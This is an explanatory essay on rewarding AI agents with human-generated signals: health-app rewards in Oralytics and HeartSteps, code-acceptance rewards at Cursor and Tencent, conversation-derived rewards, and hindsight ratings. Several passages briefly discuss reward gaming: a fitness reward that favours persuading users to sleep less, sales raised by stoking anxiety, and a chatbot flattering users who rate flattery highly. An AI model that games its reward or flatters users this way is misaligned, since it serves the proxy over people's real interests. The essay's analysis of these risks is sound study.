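# Rewarding AI agents with signals that people produce: health data, sales, ratings and user-adjusted rewards

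## What is a grounded reward, and how much of it comes from people?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward that scores how things went, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In a board game the reward is easy to choose, because a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1. On roughly that basis, programs have learned to play Go and chess better than any person. Most of what people want can't be scored so easily. Someone who hopes to get fitter, learn Spanish or get rid of a headache has to pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal.

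In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that AI agents should learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, with rewards based on measured consequences such as heart rate, exam results, sales, or a user's report that a headache has gone. Many of the quantities they list are human-generated signals, that is, signals whose value depends on a person's body, choices, performance or report.

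### The basic terms

Silver's (2015) lecture slides, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop that all these systems share. At each step *t*, the agent receives a state (whatever it can observe) and a reward, and carries out an action. The environment receives the action and returns the next state and reward. The reward is a scalar, a single number, so whatever happened to a user over the past month must be reduced to one figure before it reaches the learning algorithm.

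The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, usually a neural network, and training consists of adjusting that rule. Because an action can pay off late, many methods also learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward to expect from a given state onwards:

V = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards to come, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose a health assistant is deciding whether to suggest a hard evening run. The reward is −1 tonight, because the user sleeps badly, and +0.5 on each of the next ten days. With γ at 0.9, the run's total value is about +1.9, and an agent that maximises V suggests it. With γ at 0.5, the value is about −0.5, and the agent doesn't suggest it. Silver and Sutton want agents that accept short-term harm if a step helps over months.

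Chatbots learned from people's judgements instead, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a language model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers train the language model to score well with that network. Silver and Sutton remark that this sidestepped the need for value functions, since human experts' judgements replaced estimates the machine would otherwise have had to make. A rater who picks the better of two answers is in effect guessing how well each would turn out.

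Any proxy, whether a rater's score or a heart rate, tends to stop tracking its target once someone or something optimises it (Goodhart's law).

### Judging beforehand and measuring afterwards

Silver and Sutton object to RLHF because raters score an agent's output before anyone has acted on it. An expert scores a health agent's advice before anyone has followed it, a lesson plan before anyone has taken the lesson, or a proposed experiment before anyone has run it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement and argue that relying on it "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance".

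Training pushes the policy towards whatever the rater scores highly. If a strategy works better than the rater realises, it gets a low score and training removes it. More computing power does not bring it back, because no part of the training measures whether it worked. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained to reason from the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, while one trained on the expert answers of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by running experiments and observing the results.

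People can recognise good work that they could not have produced. A mathematician can check a proof she would never have found, and many diners who cannot bake know a good cake when they eat one. A system trained on ratings can therefore exceed its raters' own skill. Silver and Sutton sometimes put the limit at existing human knowledge, which seems too low for this reason. The objection doesn't apply to their more careful claim that the agent cannot discover strategies which the rater underappreciates. That limit matters most where inspection reveals little, as with drugs, since nobody can tell whether a drug works by reading its formula.

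Their remedy is the grounded reward, which is computed from what happened after the agent acted. In their examples, a health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, and a language tutor's reward could be the pupil's exam results. A science agent that aims to reduce global warming might be rewarded based on carbon dioxide measurements. One looking for a stronger material might be rewarded based on a simulator's figures for tensile strength (the pull a sample withstands before it breaks) or Young's modulus (its stiffness).

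The best evidence that this kind of learning goes beyond what people supply comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs, most of them written by human mathematicians over many years, and generated a hundred million more by interacting with software that checks each step. It reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. In both cases a computer can judge each attempt exactly and easily, without a person having to do or feel anything. It is therefore unclear how well the approach would work when the reward depends on a pupil or a patient.

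For Silver and Sutton, a grounded reward can still come from people. In their example, an expert cook who rates a cake recipe on paper is prejudging it, while a user who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. Both are human opinions, and the cook's is quite possibly better informed, but only the user's comes from eating the cake. They also count reports of fatigue after exercise and of pain from a headache as grounded, and they expect such reports to lead to better help than an expert's advance assessment of the recipe, exercise programme or treatment.

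A footnote gives the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience. People are part of that experience, so "experience" and "human data" are not exact opposites. On this view, a person is part of the agent's environment and responds to its actions in ways that produce measurable signals.

The line between grounded rewards and human prejudgement is less clear than the cake example suggests. Suppose a user gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up. If the reply was a joke, the user has already had its whole benefit, so the rating measures a consequence. If the reply was advice about a mole on the user's arm, the rating comes before anything that matters has happened, so it is a layman's prejudgement. A Spanish exam is also hard to classify. It comes after the teaching, which makes it grounded, but an examiner chose the questions and marked the essay, and the pupil may have been learning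 Spanish to talk to her in-laws. It makes more sense to treat grounding as a matter of degree, which depends on how much of the consequence the user cares about has happened by the time someone records the signal.

### Where the signals come from

Silver and Sutton list 23 kinds of quantity to show that agents would have no shortage of rewards. The table below sorts all of them, together with the signals from their worked examples, by how the number depends on a person. The sorting assumes that hunger and pain are the user's.

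| How the number depends on a person | Quantities in the list | Signals in the worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| No person produces it | climate metrics, power, distance, speed, energy consumption | tensile strength, Young's modulus, carbon dioxide |
| A body produces it | health metrics | resting heart rate, sleep duration, steps taken |
| Someone performs a task | exam results, productivity | Spanish exam results |
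| People make choices | sales, profit, visits, likes, income, stocks, economic indicators | none |
| Someone reports a feeling | hunger, pleasure/pain | taste of a cake, fatigue, headache pain, satisfaction |
| It depends on the task | cost, error rates, success, yields, accuracy, efficiency | none |

Twelve of the 23 items need a person to produce them, five do not, and six depend on what is being measured. An error rate, for example, needs a person if it measures a typist but not if it measures a sorting machine. Someone else might classify an item or two differently (productivity could be measured in a factory with no people), but people would still account for a large share.

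Tensile strength is a clear example of a reward that does not come from people. A steel sample breaks at a certain load regardless of who is watching or what they think. A carbon dioxide reading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion either, but human activity affects much of what the instrument measures. An agent rewarded for lowering that reading might look for a better way to capture the gas, or for ways to make many people drive less.

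A resting heart rate is also physical, and few people can change it at will, though the reading varies with coffee, illness, worry and the fit of the watch strap. Step count, which Silver and Sutton also include in their fitness example, depends partly on the user's choices, such as whether to go for a walk or shake the wrist to add steps. Exam results depend on what the pupil knows, how hard she tries on the day and which questions come up.

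Sales, visits and likes are counts of people's decisions. A shop can sell more umbrellas by making better ones or by making people more anxious about rain, and sales figures don't distinguish between the two. Reports of taste, pain or satisfaction have the opposite problem. They are often the only way to learn about what matters, because no instrument measures a headache as the sufferer feels it, but each person's scale is private, and people can exaggerate, forget or be polite.

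Silver and Sutton ask whether optimising "grounded, non-human reward signals" conflicts with the need for an AI that users can steer. "Non-human" is an odd description, because more than half the signals they list come from people. They most likely mean signals that are not a person's verdict on the agent's action. That would fit how they open their discussion of rewards, where they ask what if agents could learn from external events and signals, "and not just human preferences". But a sale records a preference, and so does a like. A sale may well be a better record than a rater's guess, because the buyer has seen the product and spends money on it.

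The case for grounded rewards rests on the idea that reality can overrule human opinion. This is true of tensile strength, where an agent can find an alloy that every metallurgist would have dismissed. When a signal passes through a person, the agent can still surpass experts, but it is limited by what that person's response can reveal. An agent that learns from the reports of people who eat its food can outdo an expert cook, but it cannot learn from differences that those people can't taste. A patient who reports how he feels can teach an assistant a lot about headaches but very little about high blood pressure, which he does not feel. Similarly, an exam stops giving information once the pupil gets full marks.

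### One signal and many skills

Silver and Sutton's view that maximising a signal such as heart rate or sales could produce general intelligence is based on a hypothesis from *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper they wrote with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. As the essay restates it, intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge naturally from maximising reward. The argument is that a simple goal in a complex environment may require a wide range of skills. To raise one shop's sales extremely well, an agent would need to handle language, stock, prices, the weather and customers' moods, though nobody rewarded it for any of those separately. In another footnote, Silver and Sutton add that the hypothesis may cover environments with people in them and rewards from human feedback.

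This is a conditional claim about capability, since they write that a single signal "may be sufficient" if the agent optimises it "with great effectiveness". It gives little indication of how much experience the agent would need, and none of whether anyone would like the result. Silver and Sutton immediately concede that pursuing one signal does not, on the surface, give users a general-purpose system they can direct, so they propose a reward function that users adjust as the agent learns.

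Signals from people are harder to collect in large numbers than other grounded rewards. AlphaProof worked through a hundred million proofs because a computer can check a proof quickly. A pupil sits a Spanish exam perhaps twice a year, and a resting heart rate takes weeks to shift. Silver and Sutton discuss this delay as a possible safety benefit. Learning that relies on physical experience can go no faster than the world does, and they suggest that this may naturally limit how fast AI improves itself. The same limit is an obstacle for anyone who wants to train a powerful agent on signals from people. One way around it is to build a simulated world that runs faster than the real one, which Silver now seems to be doing.

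### Silver and Sutton in 2026

Both men have since left to found companies. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, where he aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that finds the foundations of all knowledge for itself. The London company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round to date, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. In September it hired six people with the title of cofounder, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

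Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia Capital, which co-led Ineffable Intelligence's funding round, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company will use no pre-training and no human data. Its agent will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". That wording suggests simulation, as does Fast AI Jobs' listing for a *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* at the company. However, an investor's announcement and a job title are weak evidence for the details.

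If that is the plan, it is stricter than the one in the essay, where a small amount of human data was expected to set off a large amount of autonomous learning. Human signals would also have no obvious place in the main part of training. Engineers would have to simulate signals such as resting heart rate, and to do that well they would need a model of how people's hearts behave, which is hard to get without data from people. Alternatively, the agent could start learning from real users' signals after it has learned most of what it knows. Huang and Lin mention neither option. The examples in Silver's Cambridge talk, *The Era of Experience* (2025), do not show how human signals would fit in either, since none of them takes its reward from a person. They are AlphaZero, AlphaProof and DiscoRL, a system that discovers reinforcement learning algorithms.

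Sutton has taken a different approach. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that he and his former student Khurram Javed had started Oak Lab, which aims to build an agent that keeps learning while it runs, on about 20 watts. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake" and any simulation of the world "microscopic". He was answering a question about companies that build language models, not about Silver, but his objection applies more widely. In an example relevant to human signals, he said that what matters to him in a conversation is what the other people are thinking, and that "there's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds".

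Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that the newest self-driving companies train largely in simulation and that it works. Javed answered that engineers had to repair those simulators by hand each time they failed to match real driving. He said agents should learn from simulators, but from ones they build from their own experience and can correct on their own. By the same reasoning, an assistant would form its expectations about a user by interacting with that user. Sutton gave the intelligent assistant as an example of a machine that learns from experience, and said it "has to know what you want".

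In Oak Lab's approach, signals from people stay in the training loop for as long as the agent is in use, and they arrive only as fast as people produce them in daily life. Learning from one person at a time is difficult because updating a large network on a single user's latest example tends to ruin what the network already knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Javed gave the example of Cursor, a code editor whose autocomplete model does learn from use. As he understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and makes one update from the whole batch. Sutton says the right algorithm can cure catastrophic forgetting, and he hopes to have a much better version of learning from single examples within a couple of years. Until someone solves this problem, the clicks or ratings that a user contributes to training will mostly be a small part of a very large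 batch.

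## How does something a person does or feels become a reward?

Imagine a fitness agent on someone's phone that can suggest a walk, an early night or a day off. Its designers might give it this reward each day:

reward = w₁·steps + w₂·sleep + w₃·resting heart rate

Sensors measure the three quantities, the software scales each one to the user's own baseline, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts. The learning algorithm receives only the total and must infer which of the agent's earlier suggestions contributed to it. Each step loses information, and the people who build real systems have to choose which information to give up.

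### Measuring and scaling

A watch records movement and pulse, and its software estimates steps and sleep from them. A swimmer who leaves the watch in a locker gets no steps, and someone who lies awake but still may get credit for sleep. Whatever the sensor misses can't affect the reward, even if it matters to the user.

Even a careful measurement can leave out a lot. Oralytics, an app that researchers at Harvard, UCLA and other universities tested with dental patients in Los Angeles, combines a sensor-equipped toothbrush with prompts on the phone. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, defined the quality of a brushing session as

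Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is the number of seconds the person brushed and P is the number of seconds they pressed too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110. The cap at 180 is there to discourage overbrushing, though dentists recommend 120 seconds, so a third minute still earns reward. The trial's registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, describes the goal as two sessions a day of two minutes each, covering all four quadrants of the mouth. Q has no term for the quadrants. Two gentle minutes on the front teeth score the same as two minutes that reach every tooth.

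The fitness agent's three signals also come in different units. Daily steps are in the thousands and hours of sleep are in single digits, so steps would make up almost all of a plain sum. A common fix is to subtract the user's usual value from each signal and divide by how much that signal typically varies from day to day. If someone usually walks 6,000 steps, give or take 2,000, a day with 9,000 steps counts as +1.5.

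Scoring people against their own baselines makes them comparable, but it removes the absolute level. A person who always sleeps five hours scores zero for another five-hour night, just as someone who always sleeps eight scores zero for another eight-hour night. Designers also have to decide whether the baseline moves. If it follows the last month's average, the agent soon gets no reward for a user who climbs to 9,000 steps a day and stays there. With a fixed baseline, a user's broken ankle lowers the reward for weeks, whatever the agent suggests.

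HeartSteps, an app that encourages people with stage I hypertension (mildly raised blood pressure) to move more, uses a logarithm instead. The app can send an activity suggestion at five moments a day, and the reward for each moment is the logarithm of the number of steps the user takes in the next 30 minutes (*Personalized HeartSteps*, 2019). On a logarithmic scale, going from 200 steps to 400 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one long walk doesn't outweigh a dozen short ones. If a suggestion prompts a walk an hour later, the reward for that suggestion doesn't include those steps.

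Feelings take an extra step to convert into a reward, because the user has to put a number on them. Suppose an app asks users to rate their headache pain from 0 to 10 and uses the drop as its reward. A fall from 8 to 6 then earns the same reward as a fall from 3 to 1, though many sufferers would not consider them equal. If people skip the question on their worst days, the month's average will also understate their pain.

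### Weights and penalties

Here is one day for the fitness agent, with invented but plausible figures. The heart-rate weight is negative because a lower resting rate is usually better.

| Signal | Usual value | Typical variation | Today | Scaled value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 | +1.5 | 0.4 | +0.60 |
| Sleep | 7 hours | 1 hour | 6.5 hours | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
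| Resting heart rate | 62 | 2 | 61 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.15 |
| Total | | | | | | +0.60 |

The weights determine how many steps make up for lost sleep. An hour of sleep adds 0.3 to the reward and 2,000 steps add 0.4, so an hour of sleep counts as much as 1,500 steps. An agent therefore gets a higher reward if it persuades the user to take a 2,000-step walk and sleep an hour less. Because the reward is a sum, more of one can also offset any shortfall in the other. A four-hour night lowers the reward by 0.9, and 4,500 extra steps fully make up for it. Someone who picked 0.4 and 0.3 because they seemed sensible may never have noticed these trade-offs.

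Designers of an app that sends notifications also have to include a penalty for bothering the user. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, point out that badly delivered prompts can make a user delete the app, after which the software can neither learn from the user nor help them. HeartSteps therefore estimates the burden on the user with a running count called the dosage. At each decision, the software multiplies the old dosage by a number λ between 0 and 1, and adds 1 if any suggestion has gone out since the last decision. If λ were 0.9, the dosage would approach 10 for a user who got a suggestion every time, and would fall toward 0 once the suggestions stopped.

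Oralytics takes the nuisance out of the reward directly. The algorithm trains on

R = Q − C

where C is zero if the app stays silent. If it sends a prompt, C can have two parts:

- It includes ξ₁ if the person has been brushing well (a recent average above 111 seconds) and has had prompts more than about 50% of the time.
- It includes ξ₂ if the person has had prompts more than about 80% of the time, however well they brush.

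"Recent" means roughly the past week, with later sessions counting more. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives the same formula. The team gave good brushers the lower limit because it expected reminders to annoy them sooner.

The evidence for these numbers is thinner than their precision suggests. The 111 seconds is the median session length in an earlier study of 32 people, and experts on the team chose the 50% and 80% limits. Trella and colleagues tuned ξ₁ and ξ₂ in a simulator they built from another study, of 13 people. Neither study sent participants messages, so the data could not show how quickly people tire of them, and the team had to build an assumption about this into the simulator.

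The team judges the algorithm by total brushing quality, ΣQ. They subtract the penalty C during learning because too many prompts now are likely to make later ones less effective, not for the user's comfort. Annoyance that doesn't affect brushing isn't part of the target.

### When the number arrives and what gets the credit

The fitness agent gets the step count by bedtime and the night's sleep by morning, but improvements in heart fitness take weeks to show up. The discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards, therefore matters a lot. Gazi and colleagues give a rule of thumb that an agent with discount factor γ plans over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ at 0.9 per day, that is ten days, and a change in heart rate 40 days after a suggestion keeps about 1.5% of its value. The heart-rate term in the formula would have almost no effect on what the agent suggests. Raising γ to 0.99 extends the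 horizon to about 100 days, but then the agent has to divide credit for each result among hundreds of earlier suggestions.

Suppose the user's resting heart rate drops by two beats per minute on day 40. By then the agent has made 80 suggestions, the user has ignored half of them, and she gave up wine in week three. We can't tell from the reading alone whether the drop came from the suggestions, from giving up wine, or from both.

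Both health apps avoid most of this problem by planning only a short way ahead. Oralytics uses a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that picks the action with the best immediate reward in the current situation and ignores how the action changes later situations. Trella and colleagues expected too little data per person to learn those later effects, so they use the penalty C as a rough stand-in. HeartSteps also had a correction for later effects, but Trella and colleagues note that it depended only on past prompts and ignored how the user had been doing.

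The apps also randomise whether to send a prompt. At each decision, the Oralytics algorithm estimates how likely a prompt is to help and sends one with a probability that rises with that estimate. Some people therefore get a prompt while others in much the same situation don't, and over many decisions the effects of wine, weather and bad nights average out between the two groups. This only works when decisions are frequent and results come quickly, so a pupil's two exams a year would provide very little data to average.

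### What the tooth-brushing trial found

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people. Each person took part for 70 days, with two decisions a day, so the algorithm had 140 decisions per person to learn from. It used everyone's data to learn a single policy, which it updated each Sunday. When the team replayed the trial in a simulator, the pooled policy had an average brushing score of 69.7, slightly above the 69.4 from using a separate policy for each person.

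An engineering fault spoiled seven people's data, which left 72 to analyse. To check whether the algorithm had learned anything real, the team borrowed a test from *Did we personalize?* (2023), a study of HeartSteps data from 91 users. They reran the trial 500 times in a simulated world where prompts made no difference in a given situation, and compared the results with what the algorithm had concluded in the real trial. They did this for 16 situations and highlighted three:

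- In the evening, for someone who brushes poorly (about 28 seconds), has had few prompts and didn't open the app the day before, the algorithm learned that a prompt helps. The evidence held up.
- In the morning, for someone who brushes well (about 100 seconds), has had prompts 45% of the time and opened the app the day before, it learned that a prompt doesn't help. That held up too.
- In the morning, for someone who brushes poorly, has had prompts 45% of the time and didn't open the app, it also seemed to learn that a prompt helps. The simulated trials often produced the same pattern by chance.

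The third case shows why the test is useful, since a plot of the algorithm's growing confidence would have persuaded most people. The team left the question of whether participants brushed better overall to a separate analysis, so these results show only that the reward carried some usable information, not that the app improved participants' dental health.

*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that some prompts were credited with brushing that had already happened. For all 70 days, the app timed its prompts by when participants had said they usually brushed. The analysis covered 69 participants and 3,319 half-day windows in which the app sent a prompt. The person also brushed in 1,808 of those windows, and 47.6% of the time the brushing came first. About 860 prompts, roughly a quarter of the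 total, therefore came too late to influence the brushing. This was hard to spot at the time because the toothbrush uploaded its data only when someone put it on its charger.

If the algorithm scored each choice by the brushing in the same half-day, as the design implies, some of the brushing it counted had happened before the prompt arrived. Randomising keeps this from systematically favouring prompts, since people also brush early in half-days without one. But counting the earlier brushing dilutes the estimated benefit, so a prompt that works when it arrives in time will look less effective than it is. Changing the penalty or the algorithm would not have fixed this, so the team changed the timing. The new version keeps learning when each person tends to brush and schedules prompts before then.

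That version is running in a randomised trial, and Gullapalli and colleagues say its preliminary results agree with their earlier tests. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* appears to list this trial, with 230 participants, a start in January 2026 and completion in September 2027. Everyone gets the toothbrush, but only one group gets the coaching. Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial* gives the main outcome as whether people keep to the recommended brushing over 19 weeks. The trial should answer the question that the first trial's learning curves could not.

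Other recent trials suggest the approach is promising. Gazi and colleagues cite five papers from 2024 and 2025 on personalising health prompts this way. They also say that earlier data may transfer badly because people differ so much between deployments, and that an app gets only a limited number of interactions with each person.

### Accepted, rejected and withheld code

Assigning credit is much easier when software gets an immediate reaction. Cursor Tab, the autocomplete model Javed gave as an example, handles over 400 million requests a day. It predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The reaction comes within seconds and applies to one suggestion, so there is little doubt about which suggestion caused it.

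Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the reward with three values. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive when p, the probability of acceptance, is above 0.25, so a model that maximises the reward will show a suggestion only then. If acceptance adds a to the reward and rejection subtracts c, the threshold is c/(a + c), which is 50% when a and c are equal.

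Each reward comes from a keypress, but the threshold depends on a judgement about how much unwanted suggestions bother people. Cursor set the penalty for an unwanted suggestion at a third of the reward for a wanted one, and a programmer who finds interruptions maddening might choose a different ratio. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, seems to have used a lower threshold. A programmer who reverse-engineered it in 2022 found that it scored each suggestion with a separate small model and hid those below 15%, though Cursor's team can only guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

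The training method requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Jain says this cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from showing them fewer that they didn't want. If the old acceptance rate had been 30%, for example, 100 suggestions from the old model would have led to 70 rejections, and the new model's 79 to about 49. That is a real benefit, and it is what the reward encouraged. The figures are the company's own, though, and Jain gives no details of how it made the comparison.

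Jain says the actual reward is more complicated than the illustration, because it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to show more suggestions elsewhere in the file. Programmers still press Tab before they have run the code, so pressing it shows that the suggestion looked right to them. By the standard of the last section, that is largely a prejudgement by a well-informed person. Cursor now also trains Composer, its coding agent, on live use.

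### Rewards from conversations and edits

People who use a chatbot rarely press feedback buttons, but they often reply to its answers. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, turns those replies into training signals. It calls the approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) and presents it as part of what Silver and Sutton call the era of experience.

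A language model sorted the users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% were further attempts at the same request with some feedback, such as a request for more detail. That is about 21 times the share that expressed praise or satisfaction, which was only 1.25%. After the fifth message, further attempts with feedback made up 83% of what users wrote.

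Jin and colleagues used it in two ways. In the first, they paired the unsatisfactory answer with a model's rewrite of it that took the user's complaint into account. In the second, they summarised each user's past conversations into a short description of their preferences, which they call a persona. The model wrote 64 answers to a request, and a second network that scores answers picked the best and worst for someone with that persona. Training then made the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The reward is a ranking that software infers from what the user wrote, not a number the user chooses.

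In the paper's own evaluation, ten people each compared 50 pairs of answers. They preferred the trained models to the original (Meta's Llama 3.1, in its 8-billion-parameter version) 72.6% of the time for the first method and 74.0% for the second. Results were similar when another AI model judged the answers. The paper also reports that average scores on four science and reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8, but the users in that experiment were simulated and pointed out errors that human annotators had already found.

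Real users contradict themselves, give bad instructions and sometimes try to make the model misbehave, so Jin and colleagues used a scoring network to remove poor examples. The first method gained 23.4 points on the user-based test with this filter, but only 2.5 without it. Most of the improvement therefore depended on using a scoring network to select which users' signals to keep. Such networks are usually trained on people's ratings, so the filter brings human prejudgement back into the process.

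Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Synergy*, try to get actual numbers out of conversation. Their agent waits for a few more messages after it acts, and then a second AI model scores the action from them as −1, 0 or 1 on five counts: the outcome, whether it understood the request, how well it carried it out, how well it coordinated its tools and how clearly it expressed itself. The software keeps the five scores and, when it needs one figure, takes a weighted sum, much like the fitness formula. The scoring model also reports its confidence, c, and each past experience that the agent drew on has its value Q updated to

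(1 − αc)·Q + αc·r

where r is the score and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose α is 0.1, an experience has a value of 0.2, and the user seems unhappy (r = −1) but the scorer is only half sure. The value falls to 0.14, where full confidence would have taken it to 0.08. This is a sensible way to treat vague feedback, but the published experiments ran on benchmarks, so they don't show whether the scorer reads real users correctly.

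Programmers give a richer signal because they fix what the model gets wrong. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested at Tencent Cloud, that trains a code-completion model on the code the programmer finally leaves in place. When the completion tool receives a request, the system records the text before and after the cursor. It tracks the code between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, then treats that code as the right answer. A larger language model trims the answer to the length of a useful suggestion, and a checker removes unsuitable examples, such as those containing faulty code or passwords.

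The model trains directly to produce the programmer's version, so there is no reward in the strict sense. A reward of −0.25 only marks a suggestion as unwelcome, while a corrected line of code also shows what the model should have written. But the model learns to imitate its users, which makes it harder to find a solution that none of them would have written. That gives up some of the advantage that Silver and Sutton hoped to get from experience.

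More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used the tool daily, each making about 273 requests. Dong and colleagues trained mainly on 50,000 selected examples. Over five months the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside customers it rose from 25.01% to 37.55%. The AI's share of all code rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company. As with Cursor, a good part of the gain may come from showing fewer unwelcome suggestions. The team kept improving its data processing throughout, so the monthly figures don't show how much of the gain came from users' edits and how much from better filtering.

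Dong and colleagues also worry that a programmer in a hurry may leave a quick workaround in the final code, and that the software would record it as the correct answer. They add that on projects lasting days or weeks, it becomes hard to tell which suggestion led to the final result. The fitness agent's heart-rate reading is similarly hard to trace to a particular suggestion.

### Rating before and after the consequences

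*RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, tests Silver and Sutton's case against prejudgement fairly directly. Before rating an answer, evaluators see a simulated account of what would happen next.

Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a laptop will run a particular program. She rates the answer highly, and training on that rating makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like it. If she rated the answer a week later, after finding that the program won't start, she would rate it much lower.

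In three tasks where an AI advised consumers or clients, and in experiments with people, the method led to significantly better outcomes for users than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high. The satisfaction result suggests that immediate approval was a poor guide to which advice would help, and people's ratings became more informative when they came later.

However, the experiments support a narrower claim than Silver and Sutton's. The consequences were simulated, so the ratings could be only as good as the simulator's predictions. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not capture situations with many stages, where causes interact over a long time. Consumer advice is also a favourable case, because the result is usually clear within days. A simulator that could reliably predict how a fitness plan would affect a user's heart rate months later would already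 contain most of the knowledge the agent was supposed to gain from experience.

Ratings given after the event can also miss rare, serious harms, even if raters wait for real results. Suppose a health assistant tells 1,000 people to ignore a symptom that is serious in one of them. Afterwards, 999 people are fine, glad to have skipped the doctor, and rate the advice highly. The other person may be unable to rate it. A doctor who read the advice beforehand would mark it down every time, because she knows the risk from thousands of earlier patients. Ratings after the event are better when the consequences are quick, visible and common to most users. For rare and serious harms, a judgement made beforehand by someone who knows the odds can be better. A designer who wants to use both has to give each a weight.

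## Can an agent maximise a human signal without modelling the person?

The Oralytics algorithm maximises a human-generated signal, the brushing score, though nothing in it represents why someone skips brushing. Whether it also models people depends on what "modelling" means, and the word covers at least four things:

- A response curve records how a signal varies on average with what the agent does. A shop's demand curve, which gives the number of sales at each price, is an example.
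- User types are groups of people who respond differently, together with some way of telling who belongs to which group.
- A personal forecast predicts how one person's state will change after an action, such as how a particular user will sleep after an evening run.
- A theory of mind, as psychologists call it, is an account of what a person believes and wants, which helps to predict what they will do.

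A response curve needs no information about any individual. The other three are user models, because they let an agent predict how a particular person or kind of person will respond. An agent can have one of these models without the others. For example, software can forecast tomorrow's pulse with no information about the wearer's beliefs.

### One price for everyone

Suppose a seller pays £10 for each umbrella and sells 100 − 2p of them a week at a price of p pounds. The weekly profit is

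(p − 10)(100 − 2p)

which peaks at £800 when the price is £30. The seller needs the demand curve to work this out, but not who buys the umbrellas or why.

A trial-and-error learner can manage with even less. If it charges £20, £30 and £40 for a few weeks each, it earns £600, £800 and £600 a week and settles on £30. It only has to record which price earned the most.

The curve becomes useful when conditions change. If the supplier starts charging £20 an umbrella, a seller who knows the curve can calculate that the best price is now £35, for a profit of £450. A learner that kept only the best price it had found keeps charging £30 and earns £400 until it experiments again.

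Sales, visits and likes from large crowds mostly reward knowledge of how people generally respond. Accepted code suggestions do too, because Cursor's autocomplete model needs to estimate how likely a programmer is to accept a given edit in given code, whoever is typing. Toothbrushing may be similar, since the Oralytics team's simulator showed little difference between pooled and separate policies.

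### Two types of user

An average conceals any group that responds differently. Suppose 98% of a chatbot's users prefer candid advice and 2% prefer flattery, and they rate the replies like this:

| Users | Candid advice | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of users | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2% of users | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average over everyone | 0.790 | 0.410 |

If the agent must treat everyone alike, it should be candid, which earns 0.790. If it can tell the types apart, it earns 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802.

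The gain is 0.012, or about 1.5%, and all of it comes from the 2%, whose ratings triple. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about 0.2, a company would have to compare roughly 4,400 users on each policy to reliably detect a difference that small. A start-up might never notice the gain, but a company with millions of users easily could.

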